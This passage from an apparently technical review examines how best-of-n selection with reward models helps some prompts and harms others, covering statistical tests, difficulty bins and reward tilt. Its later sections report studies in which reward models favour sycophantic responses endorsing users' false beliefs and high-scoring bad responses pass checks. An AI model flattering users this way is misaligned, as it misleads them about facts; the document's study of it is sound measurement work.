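p = Σ [C(g−1, h) / 2^(g−1)] × P(χ²ₕ > Q), summed over h from 1 to g − 1

where χ²ₕ is a chi-squared variable with h degrees of freedom.

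Suppose four groups of prompts have estimated effects of +0.10, +0.05, +0.02 and −0.06, each with a standard error of 0.03. Dividing each effect by its standard error and squaring the result gives a total of 14.3 for the positive effects and 4.0 for the negative one. The Gail–Simon statistic Q is the smaller total, 4.0, which gives p = 0.10. An ordinary two-sided test of the fourth group alone would give p = 0.046. The Gail–Simon p-value is larger because it accounts for the chance that one of four groups looks harmed by luck.

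The documentation for Held's R function *gailSimon* shows that the test needs only an estimate and a standard error for each group. SAS's *The FREQ Procedure* describes a one-sided version, which tests whether all the effects could be positive.

Individual prompts can also serve as the groups. For the 40 prompts in the naming example, with pools of only 64 responses, a calculation that assumes Gaussian errors suggests that the test would detect opposite signs about 80% of the time. But an experimenter could identify only about two of the 20 harmed prompts from the same data. Experimenters can therefore have good evidence that selection harms some prompts without knowing which ones.

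Piantadosi and Gail (1993), in *A comparison of the power of two tests for qualitative interactions*, proposed a test based on the range of the effects as an alternative to the Gail–Simon test. The range test uses the most extreme results in each direction, so it suits cases where a few groups suffer large harm, while the Gail–Simon test adds up evidence across groups and suits harm spread over many of them.

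These methods carry over because a prompt corresponds to a group of patients and a response to one patient. Medical researchers are usually cautious about individual effects because a patient normally gets either the treatment or the control, so nobody observes both outcomes. If 54% of patients recover without a drug and 60% with it, the share who would have recovered only without it could be anything from 0 to 40%, and a larger trial of the same design wouldn't narrow this range. That caution doesn't apply to prompts, because an experimenter can sample the same prompt thousands of times with and without selection, and larger pools can determine how much the prompt's success rate changes.

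### Numbers to report

A few summary numbers can distinguish distributions that share a mean. The table compares the 100-prompt example with two other sets of 100 prompts that have the same average effect.

| | Every prompt gains 0.06 | The 100-prompt example | Six prompts gain 1, the rest 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Median | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| 10th and 90th percentiles | 0.06 and 0.06 | −0.2 and +0.5 | 0 and 0 |
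| Share gaining at least 0.05 | 100% | 20% | 6% |
| Share losing at least 0.05 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Part of all gains from the top tenth of prompts | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| Summed harm | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Summed harm is the total of all the losses. The share from the top tenth of prompts should be a fraction of total gains rather than net gain, because net gain can be close to zero or negative.

Noise distorts most of these numbers, though not the mean. If every prompt gains 0.06 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.10, the raw estimates give a summed harm of about 1.7 when the true figure is 0, and the top tenth of prompts appears to supply 31% of the gains when it supplies 10%. For the top tenth, experimenters can use one half of the pool to choose the prompts and the other half to measure their gains. For the shares and the summed harm, they need to use deconvolution or state clearly the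 shape they assume for the distribution of effects.

The report should also state which prompts it counts. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) gives best-of-32 accuracy only for prompts whose samples include both a right and a wrong answer, since every selection method scores the same on the rest. That leaves 472 prompts for GSM8K. The dataset in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* has the same restriction. The restriction is sensible for comparing reward models, but it makes selection seem to matter more than it would in use. In the 100-prompt example, dropping the 60 prompts with constant results would raise the average effect from 0.06 to 0.15 and the share of prompts harmed from 20% to 50%.

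### The outcome scale

A prompt can count as harmed under one measure of quality but not under another. Correctness is the simplest scale, because a gain of 0.1 means ten more correct answers per hundred on any prompt.

Gold-reward scores are harder to compare across prompts. Shapira and colleagues note that training on comparisons determines a reward model's scores only up to an additive constant, because the training loss depends only on differences between scores. Subtracting a prompt's baseline removes the constant, but one unit may still mean different amounts of improvement on different prompts, and prompts with widely spread scores can dominate the mean.

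Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue for using *win rate* instead of expected reward when responses aren't simply right or wrong. Win rate is the probability that the selected response beats one sampled without selection for the same prompt, with ties counting as half. Without selection, the win rate is always 0.5, so the effect of best-of-n on a prompt is its win rate minus 0.5.

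They point out that people usually judge open-ended responses by comparing them, and that these comparisons may give only an ordering, not meaningful numerical rewards. Multiplying every score by ten changes the usual squared-error measure of a reward model's accuracy but doesn't change which response best-of-n returns.

Whether best-of-n is optimal can depend on whether it is judged by expected reward or by win rate. Huang and colleagues showed that it can be suboptimal for expected reward. Sriraman and Block prove that, with a well-chosen n, it is optimal for win rate if the reward model rarely misorders pairs of typical responses. Too large an n can still lower the win rate.

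For right-or-wrong tasks, the effect has the same sign on both scales. If selection changes the success rate from p to Q, the win rate is 0.5 + (Q − p)/2, so it differs from 0.5 by half the change in success rate. For graded quality, the signs can differ. In the riddle example from the first section, best-of-4 lowers the expected gold score by 0.01 but has a win rate of 0.516. Best-of-4 usually picks the tornado response, which is well below the average gold score but still beats the mussels response.

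Win rate suits data that consist only of preferences. But it doesn't measure the size of a loss, which matters when the concern is harm. A method that returns a slightly better response 60% of the time and a dangerous one 40% of the time has a win rate of 0.6. When the scores have a meaningful unit, experimenters should report expected quality too.

A third option is to count responses below an acceptable standard. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) did this on 1,000 prompts from film reviews. As n rose from 1 to 32, mean true reward improved, while the number of unacceptable responses that the reward model rated as good rose from 104 to 210. Selection raises the winner's score on nearly every prompt, so more winners of all kinds get a good rating. The increase therefore doesn't mean that selection harmed another 106 prompts, and the total number of unacceptable responses could have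 fallen.

### Published distributions

Published distributions of per-prompt best-of-n effects are scarce. The nearest examples show success rates after selection, without subtracting each prompt's baseline.

*Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) includes a histogram of best-of-64 success rates for 500 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters wrote the responses, and a reward model called ArmoRM scored them. The success rate was between 10% and 90% on about 175 questions, so best-of-64 almost always succeeded or almost always failed on the other 325 or so. The histogram doesn't show how many questions were already at those extremes without selection. The paper gives success rates with and without selection for one question, where the rate was 30% for a single response and rose with selection, but stayed below 80% even at large n.

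Sarkar and Baichoo plot separate curves for 60 of 250 MATH-500 questions. The curves span the range from 0 to 1, while the benchmark average rises smoothly. In their newer test on 100 MMLU-Pro questions, they scored answers by the model's own average log-probability. Mean accuracy rose only from 0.736 at n = 1 to 0.767 at n = 64, but coverage reached 0.960, so much larger gains were possible.

That study also generated about 4,000 reference answers per question, enough to estimate each question's effect at n = 64 with a standard error of about 0.04. Yano and colleagues used 10,000 scored responses per problem, which would give even smaller errors, but the phase shares they published are not counts of measured gains and losses. Either dataset could be used to compute the distribution of measured effects without generating more responses.

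## Grouping prompts by difficulty

A distribution of effects shows how many prompts gain or lose, but not which ones. To find out which kinds of prompt gain, researchers divide prompts into *strata*, groups that share a stated property, and compare effects between groups. Difficulty is a common choice because a prompt's success rate limits how far selection can raise or lower that rate. Difficulty strata are usually called *bins*.

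### Ways to measure difficulty

In the MATH benchmark, every problem has a human-assigned level from 1 to 5. The levels require no extra work from the experimenter and are the same for every model, but a problem that people find hard may be easy for a particular model.

The model's own success rate avoids this mismatch but requires sampling and grading many responses. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) sampled a small Qwen model 32 times on each MATH-500 problem. The model never solved 63 problems, solved 410 at least once but at most 75% of the time, and solved the other 27 more than 75% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) measures difficulty as the expected number of samples needed to get a correct answer. This is 1/p for a success rate of p, so it ranks problems in the same order of difficulty as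 the success rate does.

Item response theory, which comes from human testing, separates the difficulty of a question from the ability of whoever answers it. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, apply it to language models. In the simplest version, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty z correctly with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

Difficulty is then a property of the question alone, and the same questions are hardest for every model. A fuller version multiplies θ − z by a discrimination parameter d, which sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose two questions have difficulty 1, but the first has d = 3 and the second has d = 0.5. A model with ability 0 solves them 5% and 38% of the time, while a model with ability 2 solves them 95% and 62% of the time, so the first question is harder for the weaker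 model but easier for the stronger one. Item-response estimates are useful for comparing models or when there are few responses per question, but a model's own p matters more for the effect of selection on that model.

An experimenter can also predict difficulty before sampling any responses. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) fitted a regression that predicts a model's success rate from its internal state after it processes the prompt. Each prediction takes one pass through the model.

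Some methods grade sampled responses without needing the correct answers. *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (2025) labels questions as difficult for a model using a reward model that scores each step of a solution. The share of questions labelled difficult closely tracked each model's accuracy. This approach is risky in a best-of-n experiment if the same reward model also selects the responses. Prompts where it gives high scores to wrong answers will look easy, even though selection is most likely to do harm on those prompts.

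### Human levels and success rates in training

Singh and colleagues compared some of these measures for choosing which problems to train a model on. They used GRPO (group-relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to each problem and rewards those that do better than the group's average. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem, and best-of-n likewise gains nothing from choosing among them.

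In each round, the filter drew 24 candidate problems and predicted the model's success rate on each. The model then trained on the six problems with predicted rates closest to one half, plus two random ones. One version of the filter predicted success from the model's internal state. Another used the model's recent average success rate on all problems of the same MATH level.

The first version raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and by 0.8 points on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion. The version based on MATH levels gained 0.2 points across two Qwen3 models, which is indistinguishable from zero. A third version, which used the model's latest results on each problem, gained 0.6 points on the Qwen2.5 model.

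An average over a difficulty level can hide the same kind of variation as an average over a benchmark. If a model always solves half the problems at some level and never solves the rest, its average success rate there is one half, but neither training nor selection can gain anything from any of them.

The experiment is suggestive but not strong evidence against filtering by human difficulty levels. The level filter had few runs, and the statistical test only ruled out changes of 2 points or more, so it could not exclude a gain as large as the better filter's 1.7 points. The better filter also had no significant gain on the larger of the two Qwen3 models when the problems came from levels 3 to 5. A success rate near one half was not enough by itself to raise accuracy. At the standard learning rate, the better filter increased the share of problems with mixed results in every setting, but accuracy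 rose mainly where the model was likely to fail on most candidates. Doubling the initial learning rate without any filter came within half a point of the accuracy reached with the better filter.

### Splitting the pool

If the bins depend on success rates, the responses that determine a prompt's bin should be separate from those that measure its effect:

1. Choose the difficulty measure, the bin boundaries and n before looking at any effects.
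2. Split each prompt's response pool at random into two halves.
3. Assign each prompt to a bin by its success rate in the first half.
4. Estimate both the baseline and the best-of-n result from the second half.
5. For each bin, report the number of prompts, the mean baseline, the mean effect and a 95% interval.

The experimenter can then swap the halves, which will move some prompts to different bins, and average the two sets of results. These two sets are not independent, so the experimenter should compute the intervals by resampling whole prompts, keeping both halves of each prompt together. Difficulty levels assigned by humans and predictions made before sampling don't depend on the responses, so they don't require a split.

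Using the same responses to group prompts by difficulty and to estimate their baseline success rates can give misleading results. Suppose every prompt has a success rate of 0.5 and the reward model's scores are unrelated to correctness, so selection has no effect. The experimenter draws four responses per prompt, uses them both to assign the prompt to a bin and to estimate its baseline, and then measures best-of-n on new responses.

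| Correct among the first four | Share of prompts | Baseline from those four | Best-of-n on new responses | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 ("hard") | 31% | 0.20 | 0.50 | +0.30 |
| 2 ("medium") | 38% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 or 4 ("easy") | 31% | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.30 |

All the prompts are identical, but selection appears to help the "hard" ones and hurt the "easy" ones because of *regression to the mean*. The "hard" prompts were just unlucky in the first four draws. If the baseline also came from new responses, it would be 0.50 in every row and the apparent effects would vanish.

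Using the same pool of responses to assign each prompt to a bin and to measure its baseline and best-of-n result removes this error but introduces another. Suppose every prompt has a success rate of 0.5 and a ranking accuracy of 0.8, so best-of-2 raises every success rate by 0.15. In pools of four responses, prompts with zero or four correct responses always show no gain, those with one or three show an average gain of 0.15, and those with two show an average gain of 0.20. Selection would appear to help most at medium difficulty, even though every prompt gains the same amount.

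*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) includes a control that shows how large such changes can be. The researchers gave a model four attempts at each MATH-500 problem before and after training. With their reward, the trained model solved 31 problems that the original model had missed in all four attempts, and it lost 15 that the original had solved. With a random reward, it gained 25 and lost 22. Chance alone would therefore probably produce most of the 31 newly solved problems. The net change, 16 problems with the real reward and 3 with the random one, is better evidence of improvement.

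Some prompts will still end up in the wrong bin because the first half contains a finite number of responses. For a prompt with a true success rate of 0.5, the estimated rate has a standard error of 0.09 with 32 responses and 0.01 with 2,048. As long as the second half is separate, these mistakes only make the bins look more similar than they are.

A bin of "unsolvable" prompts can include some that the model would solve with more attempts. A prompt with a 5% success rate has a 19% chance of getting no correct answer in 32 attempts, yet with a perfect reward model, best-of-64 would solve it 96% of the time. Some of the 63 problems that the Qwen model never solved may be like this.

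Bins also need enough prompts. In the earlier example of 100 prompts, the effects have a standard deviation of 0.23. With five bins of 20 prompts and that much variation in each, the 95% interval for a bin's mean would be about ±0.11, even with very large pools. The means of two bins would have to differ by about 0.15 for the difference to be statistically significant.

### Where gains and losses can be largest

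The formula for best-of-2, p(1 − p)(2a − 1), gives the largest effect at p = 0.5 if ranking accuracy is the same for all prompts. For larger n, the possible gains and losses peak at different success rates. The effect on a right-or-wrong prompt lies between its values under the worst possible ranking and under a perfect one:

pⁿ − p and 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − p

The possible gain is largest for prompts with a single-sample success rate of p = 1 − n^(−1/(n−1)), which is 0.50 for n = 2, 0.17 for n = 16 and 0.06 for n = 64. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) notes that each sampling budget therefore measures gains over a different range of difficulty.

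| Success rate p | Largest gain, n = 2 | Largest gain, n = 64 | Largest loss, n = 64 | Gain with an imperfect reward model, n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +0.05 | +0.91 | −0.05 | +0.08 |
| 0.20 | +0.16 | +0.80 | −0.20 | +0.22 |
| 0.50 | +0.25 | +0.50 | −0.50 | +0.25 |
| 0.80 | +0.16 | +0.20 | −0.80 | +0.12 |
| 0.95 | +0.05 | +0.05 | −0.91 | +0.03 |

The last column is for a hypothetical reward model whose score for a correct response is distributed like the highest of three scores for wrong responses. It ranks 75% of mixed pairs correctly at every difficulty. When p = 0.05, a draw of 64 contains about three correct responses and 61 wrong ones, and this reward model usually scores a wrong one highest. Its gains are therefore largest at medium success rates, whereas a perfect reward model's gains would be largest on the hard prompts.

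Large losses are possible only on prompts that the model usually gets right. If the success rate on a prompt is 0.05, even the worst reward model can't lower it by more than 5 percentage points.

These calculations predict small gains on very easy prompts and on extremely hard ones. Gains on prompts in between depend on n and on whether the reward model ranks responses to hard prompts as accurately as responses to easy ones.

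### Results by difficulty

In an early study, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) sampled 2,048 responses to each of 500 MATH problems from a version of PaLM 2, a Google model that is now out of date. They divided the problems into five equal bins by success rate. These bins predicted the benefit of extra computation better than the human-assigned difficulty levels did.

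They compared best-of-n with beam search, which uses the reward model during generation to choose which partial answers to continue. Budgets ranged from 4 to 256 responses. In the two easiest bins, beam search got worse as the budget grew, but best-of-n did not. Beam search did better than best-of-n in the next two bins. In the hardest bin, "no method makes much meaningful progress".

The result for the hardest bin fits the expected pattern. So does the finding that the more aggressive method did harm on easy problems, where accuracy has the most room to fall. But Snell and colleagues used a weighted form of best-of-n that adds up the scores of all responses with the same final answer. Because this works partly like a vote, it may keep a single wrong response with a very high score from being chosen on easy problems. Ordinary best-of-n might have done worse on them.

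They also tried to choose the best search method for each bin. They split each bin's problems into two groups, chose the method on one and tested it on the other. This corrects for choosing a method that happened to do well on certain problems. Splitting the response pool corrects for a different error, putting a problem in the wrong bin because of lucky or unlucky responses. That error is small with 2,048 responses per problem.

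More recently, *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) described a system that makes ten attempts at each problem, chooses reasoning tools and a search method for each attempt, and uses a reward model to pick the final answer. On MATH-500, the system raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 43.8% to 65.4%. The gains were strong at difficulty levels 1 to 4 and weaker at level 5, which Bilal and colleagues attribute to less reliable scores on the hardest problems.

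This explanation is plausible, but the model may also have produced fewer correct answers to choose from at level 5. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing the success rate and ranking accuracy at each level. The gains by level also reflect the whole adaptive system, not just the reward model's selection. When the researchers used the same reward model only to pick one of ten ordinary responses, accuracy rose by just 0.8 points, or four problems out of 500. The main results also come from single runs.

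*Process Reward Models That Think*, by Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), provides more direct evidence about ranking. Their reward model, ThinkPRM, writes out its reasoning about each step of a solution before scoring it. Its advantage over a conventional reward model that outputs scores directly was mainly on MATH levels 3 to 5 and on the three hardest of four bins of graduate-level physics questions. They sorted the physics questions into bins by the answering model's success rate over 32 responses.

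Both reward models selected from the same language model's responses, so differences in success rate can't explain the advantage. The conventional reward model seems to rank responses less well on harder problems. That contradicts the assumption of equal ranking accuracy and would shift the largest gains towards easier prompts. But the test included only 100 MATH problems and 86 physics questions, about 20 per level or bin, so one question changes a group's accuracy by about 5 points. It also didn't measure how much selection with either reward model improved on each prompt's baseline.

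The difficulty of level 5 problems also depends on the model. In the *Calibrated Decision Rewards* experiment, training raised accuracy by about 3 points on levels 2 and 3 and by 6.9 points on level 5. The original model's accuracy on level 5 was 44.8%, so these problems were of medium difficulty for it on average. If one study finds a larger gain at level 5 and another finds a smaller one, gains may therefore still depend on success rate in the same way in both.

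None of these studies bins prompts by success rate using one set of responses and then reports the effect of ordinary best-of-n in each bin using another set. They support the prediction that gains are small on the hardest prompts, but they don't establish where gains are largest.

### Bad responses with good scores

*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* examines a different problem with hard prompts, which it defines as those with a very low chance of an acceptable response. The problem is false acceptance, where the reward model rates the selected response as good even though it is unacceptable. When acceptable responses are rare, nearly every additional draw is another bad response that might get a high score by mistake. The paper argues that false acceptances on a hard prompt therefore become more likely as n grows, at least until n is large enough for acceptable responses to appear regularly.

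Selection can't make responses to hard prompts much worse. If only 2% of ordinary responses are acceptable, selection can lower that figure by at most 2 percentage points. But if an operator uses the score to decide whether to show a response at all, more bad responses will pass the check.

The evidence on hard prompts is limited. The count of false acceptances given earlier, which doubled between n = 1 and n = 32, covers all the test prompts, not only the hard ones. The experiment used a very small language model (270 million parameters) to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier to determine which continuations were acceptable. Results could differ for larger models and other tasks.

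To set its score thresholds, the paper identified hard prompts by drawing 150 responses to each candidate prompt and testing whether the reward model's acceptance rate was below 5%. At the chosen significance level, a prompt qualifies only if the reward model accepts no more than one of the 150. Because the test relies on the reward model's judgments, it will miss hard prompts on which the model accepts bad responses.

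### Unsolvable at one temperature

Whether a prompt counts as unsolvable also depends on how the experimenter samples. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) varied the temperature from 0 to 1.2 and drew 1,024 responses to every problem at each setting above zero.

On one problem from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters found the answer in 2 of 1,024 responses at a temperature of 0.7 and in none at 0.9. Sampling only at 0.9 would have put the problem in the unsolvable bin. This comparison alone is weak evidence that temperature made the difference, because a model with a success rate of 2 in 1,024 would get no correct answers in another 1,024 responses about 14% of the time.

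A comparison over the whole test is more convincing. Once the researchers had used another model to rule out answers reached by guessing, 13,312 responses per problem at a temperature of 0.7 solved no more problems than 1,024 did. Spreading a similar number of responses over all the temperatures solved two more of the 30 problems (6.7%).

Average accuracy barely changed with temperature, because easy problems dominate the average and the model solves them at most temperatures. Two experiments can therefore have the same average baseline but different sets of unsolvable prompts. A report should state the temperature and the number of responses used for each difficulty estimate, and both halves of a split pool must use the same settings.

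*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* found that higher temperatures tended to work best for harder problems, while Wu and colleagues found no consistent link between higher temperatures and better reasoning. So there is no general rule for converting a difficulty estimate from one temperature to another.

### Equal difficulty, opposite effects

Selection can have opposite effects on prompts with the same success rate, as it appeared to for prompts A and B in the earlier example of five-response pools. Any grouping by success rate would put A and B in the same bin.

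Suppose a bin contains 40 prompts, each with a success rate of 0.5. The reward model has a ranking accuracy of 0.8 on 20 of them and 0.2 on the other 20. Best-of-2 raises the success rate by 0.15 on the first 20 and lowers it by 0.15 on the rest, so the bin's mean effect is zero. With large pools, the 95% interval would be about ±0.05, and a reader could easily conclude that selection doesn't matter at this difficulty.

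More precise difficulty estimates wouldn't help, because these 40 prompts really are equally difficult. An experimenter can detect the problem by calculating the noise-corrected standard deviation of the effects within each bin, which is 0.15 in this example even though the mean effect is zero. If the standard deviation within bins is nearly as large as it is across all prompts, difficulty explains little of the variation, and the experimenter needs to group the prompts by something related to how the reward model ranks their responses.

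## Grouping prompts by what the reward model favours

To predict whether best-of-n selection will improve or worsen the responses to a prompt, an experimenter can choose an unwanted behaviour and measure, for each prompt, whether the reward model scores responses with that behaviour higher than responses without it. The experimenter then groups the prompts by the result.

Shapira and colleagues used this grouping to study sycophancy, which in their experiment means endorsing a false belief the user has expressed. In one of their prompts, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and says they think the answer is yes but aren't sure. A sycophantic response confirms the guess, while a corrective one explains that muscle can't become fat. As n grows, best-of-n should return more sycophantic responses if the reward model scores them higher than corrective ones, and fewer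 if it scores them lower.

### Splitting prompts by sign

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a behaviour and a rule for recognising it in a response.
2. For each prompt, collect some responses with the behaviour and some without it, and score them all with the reward model.
3. Subtract the mean score of the responses without the behaviour from the mean score of those with it. The difference is the prompt's *reward tilt*.
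4. Put the prompts with a positive tilt in one group and those with a negative tilt in the other.
5. Draw fresh responses to every prompt, run best-of-n on them, and plot how often the selected response shows the behaviour, separately for each group.

Step 5 needs fresh responses, as difficulty bins do, because prompts could land in a group by luck, and reusing the same responses would make that luck seem to confirm the grouping.

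### The sycophancy experiment

Shapira and colleagues took their prompts from SycophancyEval, a collection built on factual question sets such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. Some prompts include a hesitant suggestion, as in the muscle example. In others, the model has already answered and the user objects, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

For each prompt, the researchers generated 128 responses, instructing the model to support the user's view in 64 and to put factual accuracy first in the other 64. They then scored the responses with three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The tilt was positive, favouring agreement with the user, on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was slightly higher when the user objected to an earlier answer, and it was similar for all three reward models despite their different sizes.

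The best-of-n test used new responses from a different language model, without the instructions to agree or correct. As n grew, the sycophancy rate rose in the positive-tilt group and fell in the negative-tilt group. The tilt therefore predicted the direction of the change even though it was calculated from another model's responses.

The 30–40% figure may overstate how often these reward models favour falsehoods. One example prompt asks "What is your favorite color?" and suggests blue, which is a preference, not a false belief. The paper's prompt templates also include one in which the user suggests the correct answer, and a reward model should favour agreement there.

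### How the two trends can cancel

Here is a hypothetical set of prompts in which 35% have a positive tilt. Sycophancy starts at the same rate in both groups.

| Group | Share of prompts | Sycophancy at n = 1 | Sycophancy at n = 16 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tilt | 35% | 0.40 | 0.66 | +0.26 |
| Negative tilt | 65% | 0.40 | 0.26 | −0.14 |
| All prompts | 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

The changes cancel because 0.35 × 0.26 and 0.65 × 0.14 both equal 0.091. Selection makes sycophancy much worse on about a third of the prompts, but a plot of the average would be flat between these two values of n, and a reader might conclude that selection has no effect.

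With these shares, average sycophancy stays the same only if the rise in the smaller group is 1.86 times the fall in the larger one. If sycophancy rose by 0.20 in the smaller group and fell by 0.20 in the larger one, the average would fall by 0.06, and the method would look like a modest success.

An operator who knew which group each prompt belonged to could use best-of-16 only on the negative-tilt prompts and return an ordinary response to the rest. Average sycophancy would then be 0.31. This is difficult in practice because the operator usually doesn't know whether the user's belief is false. If the user is right, a reward model that favours agreement will tend to select better responses.

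Shapira and colleagues also compared their language model with a version trained with reinforcement learning, which was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts. Large increases on a minority of prompts could explain this. But the trained version was an existing public checkpoint, and its training reward may not match any of the reward models in the test, so the comparison is weak evidence about how the two best-of-n trends combine.

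### When the tilt gives the wrong sign

The instructions that produced the agreeing and correcting responses may also have changed their style. A model told to support the user probably writes more warmly and hedges less, and reward models may favour those qualities regardless of accuracy. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or sentiment. Using ordinary responses would avoid the problem, but few of them may agree with the user. If a model agrees only 5% of the time, 128 responses will contain about six agreeing ones.

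The tilt compares means, while best-of-n depends increasingly on the top of the score distribution as n grows. Suppose half the responses to a prompt agree with the user, and each of these scores 1. The other half are corrections, of which 95% score 0 and 5% score 10. The corrections average 0.5, so the tilt is +0.5 and the prompt goes into the positive group. Best-of-n returns an agreeing response with probability 0.975ⁿ − 0.475ⁿ.

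| n | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 0.20 |

The tilt predicts the direction correctly up to n = 27 and wrongly after that. Shapira and colleagues construct a similar case for reinforcement learning, where stronger optimisation eventually reverses the direction the mean scores predict. The tilt can even be wrong at n = 2, where the direction depends on which kind of response wins more than half of the mixed pairs. If 10% of agreeing responses score 20, the other 90% score 0 and every correction scores 1, the tilt is +1 but corrections win 90% of the mixed pairs.

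An experimenter interested in best-of-64 can avoid this problem by grouping prompts according to how much they estimate best-of-64 itself changes the behaviour. This requires far more than 128 ordinary responses per prompt, half for grouping and half for measuring.

Noise also puts some prompts in the wrong group. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 among both agreeing and correcting responses, a tilt estimated from 64 of each has a standard error of 0.18. A prompt with a true tilt of 0.1 would get the wrong sign 29% of the time, while one with a true tilt of 0.5 almost never would. As with difficulty bins, these mistakes make the groups look more alike than they are.

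The published trends are averages over each group, so they don't show how many prompts moved in the same direction as their group. Sycophancy could have fallen on a quarter of the positive-tilt prompts while the group's curve rose.

### Using only the shape of the scores

Measuring tilt requires labels for the unwanted behaviour. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) proposes a method that needs only the reward-model scores. It estimates how the highest scores are distributed at each prompt, then sets how strongly to favour the responses with those scores.

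The method scales scores to lie between 0 and 1 and calculates each response's distance from the maximum, 1 − score. It then applies the Hill estimator, a standard tool from extreme value theory, to the K responses with the highest scores:

κ = average of log(distance of response K + 1 / distance of response i), for i = 1 to K

Here K is about √n. Hsu and colleagues call the tail heavy when κ is large, which means that many responses score close to the maximum. This differs from the usual meaning of a heavy tail, in which extreme values are unusually far from the rest.

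The method converts κ into a setting α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is usually the median κ across prompts. It then picks a response at random, with probabilities proportional to

[1 + (α − 1) × score/λ]^(1/(α − 1))

where λ is a constant that the operator chooses. As α approaches 1, this weight becomes exponential in the score, which gives *soft best-of-n*, a rule that strongly favours high scores but doesn't always return the top one. At α = 2, the weight grows only linearly, as in a more cautious rule that Huang and colleagues proposed. With λ = 0.1, the exponential rule is 148 times as likely to return a response scoring 1.0 as one scoring 0.5, while the linear rule is only 1.8 times as likely.

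The table applies the formulas to two hypothetical prompts, with K = 2, κ₀ = 0.1 and λ = 0.1.

| Three highest scores | κ | α | Weight of a score of 1.0 relative to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 | 1.15 | 1.92 | 1.9 |
| 0.62, 0.61, 0.60 | 0.04 | 1.28 | 5.2 |

The method therefore uses a more cautious rule when many scores are close to the maximum and a bolder one when high scores are rare. Hsu and colleagues justify this by comparing upper bounds on how far each rule falls short of the best possible response. A smaller upper bound doesn't prove that a rule does better, so the experiments matter more.

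Hsu and colleagues estimated κ for each of 500 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions, using 1,024 responses per prompt. The estimates varied widely between prompts. They then compared the adaptive method with three fixed rules, using a separate reward model to measure true quality. Best-of-n and soft best-of-n improved at first and then got worse as n grew. The cautious rule avoided the decline but stopped improving early. The adaptive method's quality stayed high at large n.

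They also tested mathematics and multiple-choice questions with three language models and four reward models. The adaptive method beat every fixed rule in some combinations, such as Mistral-7B with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model on MATH. In others it only matched one of them, performing like best-of-n on MMLU with a Llama model and a Llama reward model, and like the cautious rule on GSM8K with two Gemma models.

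These results support adapting the selection rule, but they don't show that κ identifies the prompts where caution helps, because the curves average over all prompts regardless of κ. The main comparison also lacks a fixed rule halfway between the exponential and linear ones. Such a rule might have done as well as the adaptive one without estimating anything for individual prompts.

The shape of the scores also can't determine whether selection helps or hurts. Swapping the correct and incorrect labels on a pool of responses would reverse the effect of selection but leave κ unchanged. The method can at most limit the damage where high scores might be misleading.

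The estimate is also noisy when n is small. Its relative standard error is about 1/√K, or 50% at n = 16 and 18% at n = 1,024. Hsu and colleagues warn about samples smaller than 50 and about score distributions with several separate peaks.

### Good reward models with bad prompts

A better reward model should reduce harm overall. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a general measure of reward-model quality predicts best-of-n results. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, and for most of them the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four.

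They scored 113 reward models on the benchmark and used each one for best-of-16 on seven other tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between a reward model's average benchmark score and its average best-of-16 result was 0.87, which is strong evidence that the benchmark helps in choosing a reward model. The correlation was weaker for IFEval, which tests whether responses follow precise instructions, and for PopQA, a set of factual questions.

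But each of the 113 data points is an average over many prompts, so the correlation doesn't show which prompts a reward model harms. For example, two reward models could each rank 80% of mixed pairs correctly on prompts with a success rate of 0.5. The first ranks 80% of pairs correctly on every prompt. The second ranks every pair correctly on 80% of prompts and every pair wrongly on the other 20%. Best-of-2 raises average accuracy by 0.15 with either model, but it harms no prompt with the first and lowers the success rate by 0.25 on a fifth of prompts with the second.

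Real reward models also do better on some tasks than others. The highest-scoring one in Malik and colleagues' published ranking, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model based on Llama, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at telling on-topic responses from off-topic ones, but only 66.3% at recognising which response followed a precise instruction.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the same model and four others for sycophancy. They kept only questions on which the reward model gave the correct answer the highest score. They then added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt and checked whether the reward model switched to favouring that answer. The table compares the results for three of the models with their benchmark scores.

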